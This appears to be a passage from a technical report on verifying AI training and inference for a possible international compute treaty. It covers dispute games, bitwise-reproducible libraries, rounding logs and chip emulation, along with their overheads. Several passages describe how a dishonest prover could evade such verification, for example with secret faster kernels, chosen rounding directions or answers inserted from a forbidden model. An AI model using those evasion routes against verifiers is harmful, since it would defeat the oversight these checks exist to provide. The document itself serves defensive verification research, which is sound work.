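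The tests were also much smaller than the runs a treaty is likely to limit, which would use thousands of GPUs. Arun and colleagues trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, each on a single GPU. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model instead of training it in full, because their GPUs did not have enough memory. They left training across several GPUs to future work.

Arun and colleagues also postponed work on payments to motivate providers to take part in disputes, and on a version of the referee that could run on Ethereum. When they announced Verde, they named a smart contract and a jury of verifiers as possible referees. The smart contract would have to emulate floating-point arithmetic. The jury is closer to what states might accept.

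### What Gensyn has deployed

On 27 August 2025, Gensyn introduced Judge, an application built on Verde, on its public test network. Judge runs an AI model that evaluates the output of other models or decides a question, and lets other people check the decision. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* contrasts this with evaluations by closed models such as GPT-5, whose owners can change them without notice. In the first demonstration, small models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as the evidence appeared piece by piece, and Judge then decided which answer was correct.

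Software often splits one operator into several or fuses several into one, so the operations a chip performs may not match the client's graph, which makes the disputed operator harder to find. Judge addresses this with Gensyn's compiler, which labels each operation with the node it came from so that the parties can trace a disputed operation back to the graph. If a node runs as a rearrangement, a multiplication and an addition, for example, all three operations get the same label.

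Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* states that Judge already uses both Verde and RepOps. Other documents support this claim more clearly for reproducible execution than for the dispute game. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (December 2025) describes a market in which people bet on the outcome of questions, at first on which AI model would win a competition. It says that settlement through Verde will begin once the integration is "feature complete". Until then, Gensyn planned to publish the evaluations openly.

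Gensyn (2026) launched Delphi on 22 April 2026. Under the procedure in Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a market's creator runs the chosen AI model, pastes in the result and selects the outcome it indicates. Winners can then claim their money. The procedure has no challenge period and no referee. For markets Gensyn labels verifiable, the result includes a receipt with hashes of the model version, prompt, settings and output.

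Anyone who doubts the result can re-run the whole job from the receipt, which Gensyn's *Introducing REE* calls verification. REE is the software package that creates the receipts and uses RepOps to make results match across machines. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges that if the creator of a market on oil prices enters the wrong price, the re-run will still match.

A full re-run is practical here because settling a market only requires one model to answer one prompt. A dispute game becomes useful when the job is too large for the referee to repeat, as with a long training run. REE covers only inference, and Gensyn has archived the training applications from its test network. The documentation warns that receipts from earlier versions of REE may not match when checked with version 0.8.0, and recommends checking each receipt with the version that created it. Treaty parties would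 likewise have to keep the exact software used for a run for as long as either side could challenge it.

The financial penalties are not fully in place either. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the deposits that dishonest operators would lose will be "phased in over time".

There appears to be no public record of anyone using Verde in a dispute over real money, and no independent test of the protocol. Eight of the nine people who wrote the Verde paper worked at Gensyn, and the ninth was affiliated with the research arm of a16z crypto, which invested in Gensyn. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Delphi's contracts, but the audit described in Gensyn's *Building Delphi* covered pricing and how the markets operate. In May 2026, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) won the Best Poster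 Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The award suggests that other researchers find the work interesting, but it does not show that anyone has replicated it.

The underlying logic has stronger independent support. Ceresa et al. described dispute games in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and produced winning strategies for an honest player on either side. Their proofs cover general games on binary trees, so they do not show that Gensyn's software implements the rules correctly.

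### Checking one interval instead of repeating the run

The second full run in Verde takes a lot of compute, but it lets the first comparison, between the two final hashes, test all 100,000 steps at once, because each state depends on all the states before it.

A treaty verifier would have no second run to compare with. Shavit had already rejected a full replay because it would cost too much and expose secrets, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also rule out doubling the cost of training. They cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100 chips.

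Gensyn has outlined a cheaper variant of Verde that works with only one full run:

1. The trainer runs the whole job, stores several checkpoints and commits to them.
2. The blockchain chooses an interval between two checkpoints at random.
3. A verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of the interval, re-runs the interval and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end.
4. If the results differ, the trainer and the verifier use Verde's dispute game to find the step and the operator.

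In the running example, the verifier repeats 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, so training and checking together use the compute of 1.01 runs instead of two. If a dispute follows, it begins with hashes at every tenth step of the chosen interval and then proceeds as before.

This variant is a closer precedent for a treaty than the full protocol, and it resembles the partial replay that Shavit proposed. Verde adds a way to settle the dispute when the verifier's result does not match the trainer's. The variant is less developed than the full protocol, since Gensyn presents it as an extension and reports no experiments with it. A trainer who cheated in an interval that was not replayed would escape detection, so Gensyn relies on a penalty far larger than the payment for the job to discourage cheating.

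Gensyn proposes a similar saving for inference. A language model normally generates an answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. A verifier who already has the finished answer can check all its tokens in a single pass, so checking a 500-token answer takes one pass instead of 500. This could greatly reduce the compute needed for the sampled inference checks that Baker and colleagues propose.

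The trainer must commit to its checkpoints before anyone chooses the interval. Otherwise, it could train honestly only in the interval that will be checked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their proposal for cryptographic proofs. An auditor signs the end of the trainer's chain of hashes before opening the random seed that determines which steps to check. Two states would also have to agree on how to choose the interval, because the trainer would pick one it knows to be clean and the verifier might pick one that reveals the most about its rival's methods. Gensyn's network uses its blockchain to choose the interval, but a treaty would need another source of random numbers that neither side controls.

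Storage limits which steps an auditor can choose to check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 GB, so a rolling record of the last 100 steps needs 81 TB, and a record of every step in a 100,000-step run would need 81 PB. To make the whole run checkable without storing that much, they suggest replaying from occasional checkpoints, which is the same trade-off between storage and repeated computation as in Phase 1.

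The random-interval variant also requires the trainer to reveal more. A verifier who re-runs a single interval needs that interval's starting checkpoint and data before any dispute begins. When two providers both run the whole job, they exchange only hashes and records until the referee needs the inputs of one operator.

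## Libraries that make different processors produce identical bits

A dispute game compares hashes, so it works only if honest parties get the same numbers down to the last bit. Ordinary machine-learning software does not guarantee this. Computers round nearly every floating-point result, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by an AI company, illustrates the problem with three numbers, 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

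(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Writing out 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, but the number format in this example keeps only about 16. On the first line, the computer therefore drops the 0.1 before it subtracts. On the second line, the two large numbers cancel, leaving 0.1. The computer follows the rounding rules correctly both times.

In training, the differences usually affect only the last few bits, but they have many chances to arise because each entry in a matrix product can be a sum of thousands of terms. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

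Two honest processors often add in different orders because they divide the work differently. An ordinary processor (CPU) may add a long list from beginning to end. A GPU splits the list into parts, sums them at the same time and then combines the subtotals, and the number of parts depends on the chip, the software and the size of the matrix. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a training run at Gensyn that others can replay on different hardware, and they had to remove several other causes of disagreement:

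- A chip can compute *a* × *b* + *c* as one instruction and round once, or as two instructions and round twice.
- Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, whereas CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default.
- To divide by a whole number, a CPU performs the division, while the same line of code on an Nvidia GPU multiplies by a rounded reciprocal.
- A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU draw different random numbers from the same seed.

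A single differing bit is enough to ruin a dispute game, because it changes the hash just as an invented result would. A rounding difference can also hide cheating. Suppose a provider invents the result of step 70,437, as in the earlier example, but its GPU rounds one sum in step 1 differently from the honest provider's GPU. The game then ends at step 1 without reaching the false step, and the honest provider may lose.

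### How RepOps fixes the order of a sum

Gensyn's RepOps library rewrites neural network operators so that every processor rounds in the same order. Arun and colleagues fix the order only where it affects the result, because fixing it everywhere would leave most of a GPU's cores idle.

Matrix multiplication shows how this works. To multiply a matrix *A* by a matrix *B*, a program runs three nested loops:

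1. The first loop goes through the rows *i* of the result.
2. The second goes through the columns *j*.
3. The third computes the entry *C*[*i*][*j*] by adding up the products *A*[*i*][*k*] × *B*[*k*][*j*] for every *k*.

The entries of *C* do not depend on each other, so the GPU can compute them in any order or all at once. Only the third loop contains a sum. RepOps runs that loop from the first *k* to the last on every device, so the sequence of roundings is always the same.

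RepOps computes each entry of a matrix product by adding its terms one at a time. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices produces more than a million entries, each a sum of 1,024 products, which is enough to occupy a GPU's cores without splitting the sums. Two 256 by 256 matrices produce only 65,536 entries, so a GPU would normally split each sum to use more of its cores. RepOps prevents this, and Arun and colleagues report that multiplication at this size takes about 200 percent longer than usual.

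IEEE 754, the common standard for floating-point arithmetic, prescribes how to round an addition or a multiplication but lets chip makers approximate functions such as the exponential, sine and hyperbolic tangent. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the fast approximations built into Nvidia's GPUs can differ from the correctly rounded result by up to two units in the last place. RepOps instead computes these functions from basic operations in a fixed order.

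Microsoft released the RepDL library in 2023. Arun and colleagues, who extended its approach to language models, describe it as the earliest open-source set of operators made reproducible by controlling the order of arithmetic. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare such systems and list RepDL as evaluated only in 32-bit arithmetic and partially reproducible across hardware. They found no reported figure for its overhead.

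### What RepOps costs on one GPU

Arun and colleagues measured how much longer models take with RepOps than with PyTorch and Nvidia's optimized operators:

| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
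| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

A 30-day training run would take 50 days with 67 percent overhead and 142 days with 374 percent. The lower figure comes from the GPU with more memory, which is closer to what a large developer would use. DistilBERT does worst on the A100 partly because it consists of smaller operations and partly because it uses several operators that Gensyn had not optimized.

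The paper gives inconsistent figures for the overhead on large matrix multiplications. Its introduction says below 30 percent, a later passage says 30 to 60 percent, and the benchmark section reports about 35 percent on the T4 and 60 to 70 percent on another Nvidia GPU, the RTX 3090. Whole-model measurements are a better guide because they include everything else a training step does.

Those measurements understate the overhead of adopting RepOps, because both sides of the comparison used 32-bit arithmetic. Developers of large models mostly train in 16 bits or fewer, which is much faster on current chips. A state that adopted this version of RepOps would therefore lose that speed on top of the overhead shown in the table.

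In announcing Judge, Gensyn said that it runs on a newer "Reproducible Runtime" but gave no speed. Donaghy and colleagues compared the speed of a later version of RepOps with that of an optimized 16-bit PyTorch program that trained the same model on the same data. On eight H100 GPUs, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast as RepOps in 16-bit arithmetic, and 6.8 times as fast when RepOps stored the numbers in the model's linear layers as 8-bit integers. Adding integers gives the same exact result in any order, so RepOps can use the GPU's fast matrix units without controlling their internal sums.

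### Determinism that laboratories want for themselves

AI laboratories have their own reasons to remove some of this variation. When something goes wrong in a training run, such as a sudden jump in the error, engineers who cannot repeat the step exactly have trouble telling a hardware fault from a flaw in the code. *DASH* (2026), a paper on speeding up reproducible training, describes bitwise identical runs as increasingly standard practice in industry.

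Thinking Machines Lab began with inference, where a model on a server can answer the same prompt differently even when it always picks the most likely token. This happens even though a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data usually returns the same bits. The lab traced the differences to the number of requests the server processes at the same time, because the software splits sums differently for different batch sizes.

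To measure the effect, the lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

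The kernels were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the fastest deterministic version. Other engineers soon reduced the difference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the kernels to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting overhead at about 34 percent.

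*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for pre-training, later training and inference. DeepSeek's engineers wanted them for debugging and for consistent behavior between these stages. They replaced Nvidia's standard matrix multiplication library because it could not provide batch invariance. They also changed the backward pass of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. The usual software lets the GPU's cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the bits differ on each run. DeepSeek gives each core its own buffer, then adds up the buffers in a fixed order. The company claims that the whole set of kernels adds minimal overhead, but the report gives no percentage and nobody outside the company appears to have checked.

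This is good evidence that a leading developer will accept determinism when it is useful and adds little overhead. It is weaker evidence for a treaty, because DeepSeek's engineers need their own machines to produce the same results as each other and have no reason to care whether a rival's machines would too. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where the same machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility across different hardware. Rhyner and colleagues' comparison shows that reproducibility across hardware can slow training much more. They list an overhead of 2 percent for repeated runs in one configuration using the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software. EasyScale, a system for training on changing numbers of GPUs, has an overhead below 1 percent, but this rises to 236 percent when image models have to produce the same result on different types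 of GPU.

### Adding numbers across many machines

The first version of RepOps covered one GPU. Large runs use thousands, and combining their results at every step requires further sums. In data parallelism, each GPU processes part of the batch, and the GPUs then add up their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share one matrix multiplication and add their partial results. Developers can also split a long text between GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues point out that changing the number of GPUs in any of these arrangements changes where the sums are split. NCCL, the library that carries data between Nvidia GPUs, also selects an order of addition based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network's wiring.

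Donaghy and colleagues fixed all of these orders for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that they trained on 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. Within a machine, the program adds the gradients in the order of the GPUs' numbers. Between machines, it adds them in pairs. With four machines the sum is always

(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + (*g*₃ + *g*₄),

where *g*₁ is the first machine's gradient, and never ((*g*₁ + *g*₂) + *g*₃) + *g*₄. An auditor with a single GPU or laptop can then do the work of all 48 GPUs one after another and add the results in the same pairs. Without this rule, the auditor's sum would differ from NCCL's by about one part in a hundred billion, which is still enough to change the hash.

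The auditor also needs the same data in the same order. Ordinary software assigns texts to GPUs in a way that depends on the number of GPUs. OPEN-1B's software creates one sequence of texts from the random seed before distributing it, so the sequence stays the same if a machine fails and the run continues on fewer GPUs.

Fixed-order addition between machines took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's method with two machines, 1.59 times with four and 3.54 times with six. The slowdown is worst with six partly because six is not a power of two, so some machines have no equal partner. The method would also become less efficient on larger clusters, because it sends the whole gradient again in each round of pairing, whereas NCCL sends it in small segments. Four machines need two rounds, and 1,024 would need ten.

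Overall, RepOps took 5.2 times as long as PyTorch on the six machines. The gap was smaller than on one machine, mostly because the cluster's slow network limited PyTorch's speed, so it could be wider on a large data center's faster network. Hashing the full training state added six seconds to each step, or 21 percent of the running time. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of that by hashing on the GPU.

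Training on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for PyTorch, it would have taken about four days.

OPEN-1B is the best available demonstration that replay can extend beyond one GPU, and Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a program for auditing any step. But the run was small, and the company has an interest in the result. Rhyner and colleagues note that the paper claims the training can be repeated on any number of devices but reports no such replay. The underlying library is also proprietary, and rival states would be unlikely to accept it unless they could inspect the code.

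### Low precision and different chips

Fixing the order of operations is not always enough when training uses fewer bits per number. On modern GPUs, matrix multiplications run on tensor cores, units that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. Software can choose the order of the blocks, but the chip's wiring determines how the numbers inside a block are added. According to Cankaya, Nvidia's A100 lines up the products with the largest one, cuts off any digits outside a 26-bit window and adds what remains. Other generations use different windows or block sizes, so two chips can run the same instructions and get different bits.

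*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes avoiding tensor cores for 32-bit sums, but tensor cores are the fastest part of the chip. CertiSum uses tensor cores and checks whether they rounded anything. Rhyner and colleagues designed it for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each group of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale.

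If all the scales are equal, every product of two such numbers is a whole number of quarters, because the smallest nonzero product is 0.5 × 0.5. The largest is 6 × 6, or 144 quarters, so a sum of 4,096 products can't exceed 589,824 quarters. The tensor core keeps its running total in a 32-bit format that can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, so it never has to round. Without rounding, the result doesn't depend on the order of addition or the make of the chip.

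When the scales differ widely, the total may not fit in 24 bits. CertiSum calculates an upper bound on each sum while it converts the numbers to 4 bits. If the bound is below 2²⁴, it keeps the tensor core's fast result. Otherwise, it recomputes that entry with a slower, exact method. On one training dataset, 99.2 percent of matrix multiplication results needed no more than 24 bits. The bound is rarely low enough for attention and weight gradients, so CertiSum uses exact kernels for those from the start.

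Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and got identical bits on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200. On the AMD chips, changing how the work was divided among GPUs didn't change the bits either. With larger inputs, training steps took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than the same 4-bit training without exact sums. That is far less overhead than OPEN-1B's, and 4-bit training with CertiSum was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. However, the method depends on a number format with very few possible values, and a 200-step test on a handful of GPUs cannot show that it would work for months on thousands.

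Stochastic rounding is another difficulty. Developers who train with few bits sometimes round numbers up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors cancel on average. DeepSeek does this when its GPUs exchange some of V4's gradients. Two runs will match only if the random choices are the same in both. Donaghy and colleagues' general random number generator would help here too, because it calculates each number directly from the seed and a position, so the result does not depend on which GPU uses it or when.

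### When the model generates its own training data

Much of the later stage of language model training uses reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A replay of such a run has to reproduce the answers as well as the weight updates.

Developers usually generate answers with one program and train on them with another. *Detent* (2026), which describes a system for making the two agree, explains that their sums differ because the model generates one token at a time, while the training program processes all the tokens of the finished answer together. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer.

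This mismatch causes trouble even for developers who have no interest in verification. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's scores collapsed partway through training when the lab left the mismatch uncorrected. Training ran smoothly when the generation and training programs produced identical bits, although a statistical correction also worked. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a bitwise consistent run on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Laboratories thus have a commercial reason to make generation and training match, but some may use the statistical correction instead.

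In both experiments, the current version of the model generated the answers. Asynchronous generation is harder to replay. To avoid leaving GPUs idle, some generate answers while others update the model. The model may change several times before an answer is finished, and a long answer can begin under one version of the weights and end under another. Which answers enter the next batch also depends on which GPUs finish first. Deterministic kernels do not solve this problem, because the training run now depends on the timing of the machines.

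The prover could solve part of the problem by recording the answers in the order in which training used them. A billion tokens at four bytes each take up 4 GB, which is small next to a 96 GB checkpoint. The verifier can then treat the answers as fixed data and replay the updates. The record would not prove that the model wrote those answers, since a state could insert answers from a forbidden model or from a dataset it wanted to hide. The verifier would therefore also need to regenerate a random sample, which requires the version of the weights that produced each token and the batch size at the time. If the model searched the web or used outside software while writing, the prover also has to record the responses it received, and the verifier may have no way to check them.

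### Does everything in the software have to match?

Bitwise reproducibility has a reputation for being fragile. Donaghy and colleagues concede that if even one operation fails to reproduce, nobody can verify the training run across different vendors' hardware. Mundane details can cause such failures. Their software shuffles each data source's files using the source's name, and they had to replace Python's built-in hash function because it would have given a different order each time the program started. A large developer's code contains many more such details, and the people who write it update it constantly and did not have a foreign inspector in mind.

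Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a reply. Most of what affects the bits stays the same throughout a job and is easy to write down. He ran several language models with unmodified software on rented Nvidia GPUs and got identical results whenever the following matched:

- the model of GPU
- the versions of the software
- the number format and the kernels that handle it
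- the number of GPUs that share each layer
- the batch size

GPUs of the same type produced matching results even when they belonged to different cloud companies. The contents of other requests in a batch didn't affect the results, so a prover would only have to log one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model. An older kernel for models stored as integers was an exception, because it adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. A major update to Nvidia's software also changed the models' intermediate results by 1 to 5 percent.

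The reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Cankaya tested inference, and such unordered additions are still common in the backward pass of training, although DeepSeek has shown that developers can replace them. And recording the conditions helps only a verifier who can recreate them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls bit-exact reproducibility "a *tractable engineering problem*". That seems fair for inference and for training on a few dozen GPUs, but it remains a prediction for a run on thousands of GPUs with asynchronous reinforcement learning.

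### Would a state slow down its leading runs?

The answer depends mainly on how different the two sides' machines are. Applied to a 30-day training run, the published overheads would have these effects:

| System | What can differ between the two runs | Extra time | Added to a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, deterministic mode | Nothing | 2% | 14 hours |
| CertiSum | Number of GPUs; AMD or Nvidia chips | 12–61% | 4–18 days |
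| RepOps in OPEN-1B | CPU, Nvidia or Apple chips; number of GPUs (claimed) | 420–580% | 126–174 days |

The figures are not strictly comparable because each system started from a different baseline, and none were measured on a run as large as those a treaty would limit.

A government would probably accept 14 hours, especially if its engineers wanted deterministic runs anyway, but it would probably refuse an extra four months. The developer could instead use five times as many GPUs, but that would raise the cost of a run like Llama 3.1 405B from the $60–120 million mentioned earlier to $300–600 million. Gensyn faced this problem when it trained OPEN-1B. Donaghy and colleagues write that, because of the overhead and limited resources, they trained the model on a tenth of the tokens that a comparable open model had received, and it scored lower on standard tests as a result.

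Governments in a race care about their relative position, so a treaty could make a moderate slowdown easier to accept by imposing it on both sides. The slowdown would not tighten a limit measured in FLOP, because reproducible kernels do roughly the same arithmetic at a lower speed. But each government would have to believe that the other was using the slower software for all its important runs. A state that trained an undeclared model would use the faster software, so only declared runs would be slowed.

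A very slow library would also make it possible to cheat. For example, a state could secretly write kernels that produce the same bits as the agreed library in a fifth of the time. It could then finish the declared run early, report that it took the full period, and use the GPUs for something else. Replays would not reveal this because the bits would still match. Cankaya likewise warns that a prover could hide extra computation behind unreported optimizations. The two sides would therefore have to improve the agreed library together and keep it close to the fastest the chips allow.

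The simplest arrangement is to give the verifier the same model of chip, the same software and the same number of GPUs in each group, so that ordinary determinism is enough. Shavit's trusted cluster could be built this way if the prover supplied the chips and the verifier could check them for tampering. This becomes harder if one side restricts exports of its best chips or the other relies on domestic ones. For a treaty between the United States and China, the most important pair of chips would be Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek tested part of V4's software on both, but neither Donaghy and colleagues nor Rhyner and colleagues report a bitwise match on Ascend.

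## Replay without a common library: rounding logs, emulation and tolerances

The reproducible libraries that cover the widest range of chips also slow training the most, and rival states would have to negotiate over every line of their code. A verifier can instead deal with rounding by copying the prover's borderline rounding decisions, imitating the prover's chip in software, or accepting results that differ slightly from its own. These methods differ in how much they burden an honest prover and how much room they leave for cheating.

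### Copying the prover's rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which both sides compute in more bits than the finished model needs and round the result after every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass. In the experiments, the GPUs compute in 64 bits and round to 32. When two GPUs add numbers in different orders, their results usually differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding removes the difference.

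Rounding fails to remove the difference between two results when they lie on either side of a halfway point. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the prover's GPU computes 2.4999 while the verifier's computes 2.5001. The prover gets 2 and the verifier gets 3, so rounding has made a tiny difference much larger. To prevent this, the prover logs which way it rounded, and the verifier follows the log. Here the log records "down", so the verifier also rounds to 2.

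Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the prover computes 2.0001 and the verifier 1.9999, both get 2, the prover by rounding down and the verifier by rounding up. A verifier who copied "down" would get 1 instead. To prevent this, the prover logs a direction only when its result is further than a set threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise logs "ignore". The threshold is at least a quarter of the gap between neighboring numbers.

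Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on Shakespeare. With every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU, the prover and the verifier ended with identical weights. When they rounded without using the log, the two models diverged. In the unoptimized prototype, training took the prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The need for higher precision would hurt a large developer more, because it relies on training in 16 bits or fewer for speed.

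The log is the main burden. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 243 combinations and fit into one byte. After further compression, one training step produced 18 to 20 MB of log for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB for ResNet-50. For GPT-2, that is less than a hundredth of the 2.78 GB that saving the weights at every step would take.

The comparison becomes less favorable as training gets longer, because the log grows with the number of results that the layers produce, and so with the number of tokens. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, or about 35 KB of log per token. At that rate, the 400 billion tokens of Gensyn's OPEN-1B run would have produced about 14 petabytes, and a larger model produces more results per token. The verifier needs almost none of this log. In the experiments it corrected only 20 to 25 roundings per step, and none with coarser rounding, but the prover can't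 tell in advance which entries the verifier will need.

A prover might avoid most of the storage by logging only the segments the verifier selects. GPUs of the same type repeated their own results exactly in these experiments, so the prover could write the log while re-running a selected segment. It would have to keep the original type of GPU available and re-run every selected segment.

The method also assumes that, for any layer, two GPUs' results never differ by more than a set fraction of the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers. Arun and colleagues, who designed Verde, reject this assumption. Srivastava and colleagues found that a quarter of the gap was enough for the usual layers, but they did not prove it. The sum of 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ from the previous section is a counterexample in principle. Ordinary training rarely combines such extreme numbers, but a single failure would ruin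 a dispute game.

A dishonest prover that knows the verifier's type of GPU could also work out which roundings the verifier will copy from the log and choose the direction it records for each. With 21 such roundings in one step, it could produce any of 2²¹ (about two million) slightly different models, all of which would pass. Srivastava and colleagues reply that all of these models come from the declared data and settings, and that they differ less from each other than models trained on the same data in different orders. A client who would have accepted any order has little reason to object. The paper leaves open what a prover could achieve by choosing among these models deliberately, which a treaty party would want to know before relying on the method.

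### Imitating the prover's chip

With emulation, the prover trains or answers queries at full speed on its usual software, while the verifier runs a program that reproduces every rounding the prover's hardware would have made. This is possible because the wiring of a tensor core fixes its reduction tree, the order in which it adds numbers.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out these patterns for three generations of Nvidia GPUs. On the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, a tensor core multiplying 16-bit numbers adds the first eight products to its running total, then adds the next eight to the result. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds all sixteen products to the total at once and keeps one more bit during the addition. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

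Nvidia publishes only some of this, so the researchers tested the chips with chosen inputs. To measure how many digits a tensor core keeps, they made it add 1, −1 and a tiny number, 2^−*c*. The first two cancel, so the exact answer is 2^−*c*. They increased *c* until the core returned something else, which meant the tiny number had fallen outside the digits it keeps.

Another test reveals the order of addition. The researchers put large numbers that cancel into some positions and tiny numbers into the rest, then replaced the large numbers with zeros. If the two outputs match to the last bit, the chip adds together the positions that held the large numbers before it adds anything else. If not, it added some of the tiny numbers to a large one before the large numbers cancelled, and those tiny numbers lost digits.

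Small differences in wiring can change a result completely. Badash and colleagues give the sum

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001,

for which an L40S returns 0 and an A100 returns 0.0020. Their emulator, which runs on an ordinary CPU, matched the GPUs on all of 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices, and on products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. It covers only matrix multiplication. They left attention, convolution and complete models to later work.

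Cankaya has emulated a complete forward pass. His program imitates Nvidia GPUs on a CPU and predicts the intermediate results of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. For the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, it matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit when the GPUs used an open library of matrix kernels. For an attention block on the A100, all of the roughly 71 million intermediate numbers matched on a text of 4,000 tokens. He also ran all 36 layers in sequence on texts of 32 and 250 tokens and again found no difference.

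To build the emulator, Cankaya recorded the GPU's approximate exponential for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table. He also had to reproduce a place where Nvidia's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's standard matrix library chooses a kernel according to the size of the matrices, but he found no obvious rule behind the choices, so he cataloged them. The emulator still fails in one known case. For a 100-token text on an H100, the library chose a proprietary kernel that he had not modeled, and 37.9 percent of the numbers in one matrix product differed.

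For this to work, the prover has to record the exact weights and the conditions that Cankaya had to match in his repeated runs, such as the GPU model, software versions and batch size. Keeping this record takes almost no effort, but disclosing it is harder because a leading developer writes many of its own kernels, and the verifier would need to know exactly how each one orders its sums.

The record is useless if the software uses atomic additions, which add results to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. That order can depend on which parts of the GPU are waiting for memory, or on whether the chip has slowed down from heat, and an emulator cannot predict it. Of the large mixture-of-experts models that Cankaya ran, which use only part of their weights for each token, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave results that varied between runs. He traced the variation to atomic additions in the step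 that unpacks the model's 4-bit weights.

Atomic additions are more of a problem in training than in inference. FlashAttention-3, a fast program for computing attention, uses them in parts of its backward pass on Hopper GPUs, and some programs for normalizing a layer's output use them for weight gradients. Developers can replace these additions, as DeepSeek has. The demonstrations above all concern inference or single matrix products, and neither Cankaya nor Badash and colleagues emulated a backward pass, an optimizer update or the addition of gradients across GPUs. Cankaya's emulator also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, although he expects them to need no new kinds of arithmetic.

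Emulating other companies' chips would require the same probing. Other researchers have already probed the matrix units of some AMD chips. To emulate Huawei's Ascend processors, a verifier would first need some to test, and would have to trust that they behave like the ones in its rival's data centers.

### Is emulation fast enough?

Badash and colleagues needed 41 to 53 seconds to compute one product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. That is fast enough for a referee checking a single operator at the end of a dispute game. The referee could imitate the prover's GPU on an ordinary computer, so the prover would not need RepOps.

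At the measured speed, replay would take too long. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one pass of the running example's 8-billion-parameter model over a million-token batch would take the same processor more than two months. A verifier that wants its own history to compare with the prover's would still need the right GPUs for most of the work.

Cankaya is more optimistic about inference, because a verifier can check a small random sample. In his example, a service's model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and the verifier re-runs 3,200 texts a day, each 6,000 tokens long. If the prover has misreported one text in a thousand, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. The arithmetic alone would need about three large server processors, and Cankaya multiplies this by at least ten to allow for emulation.

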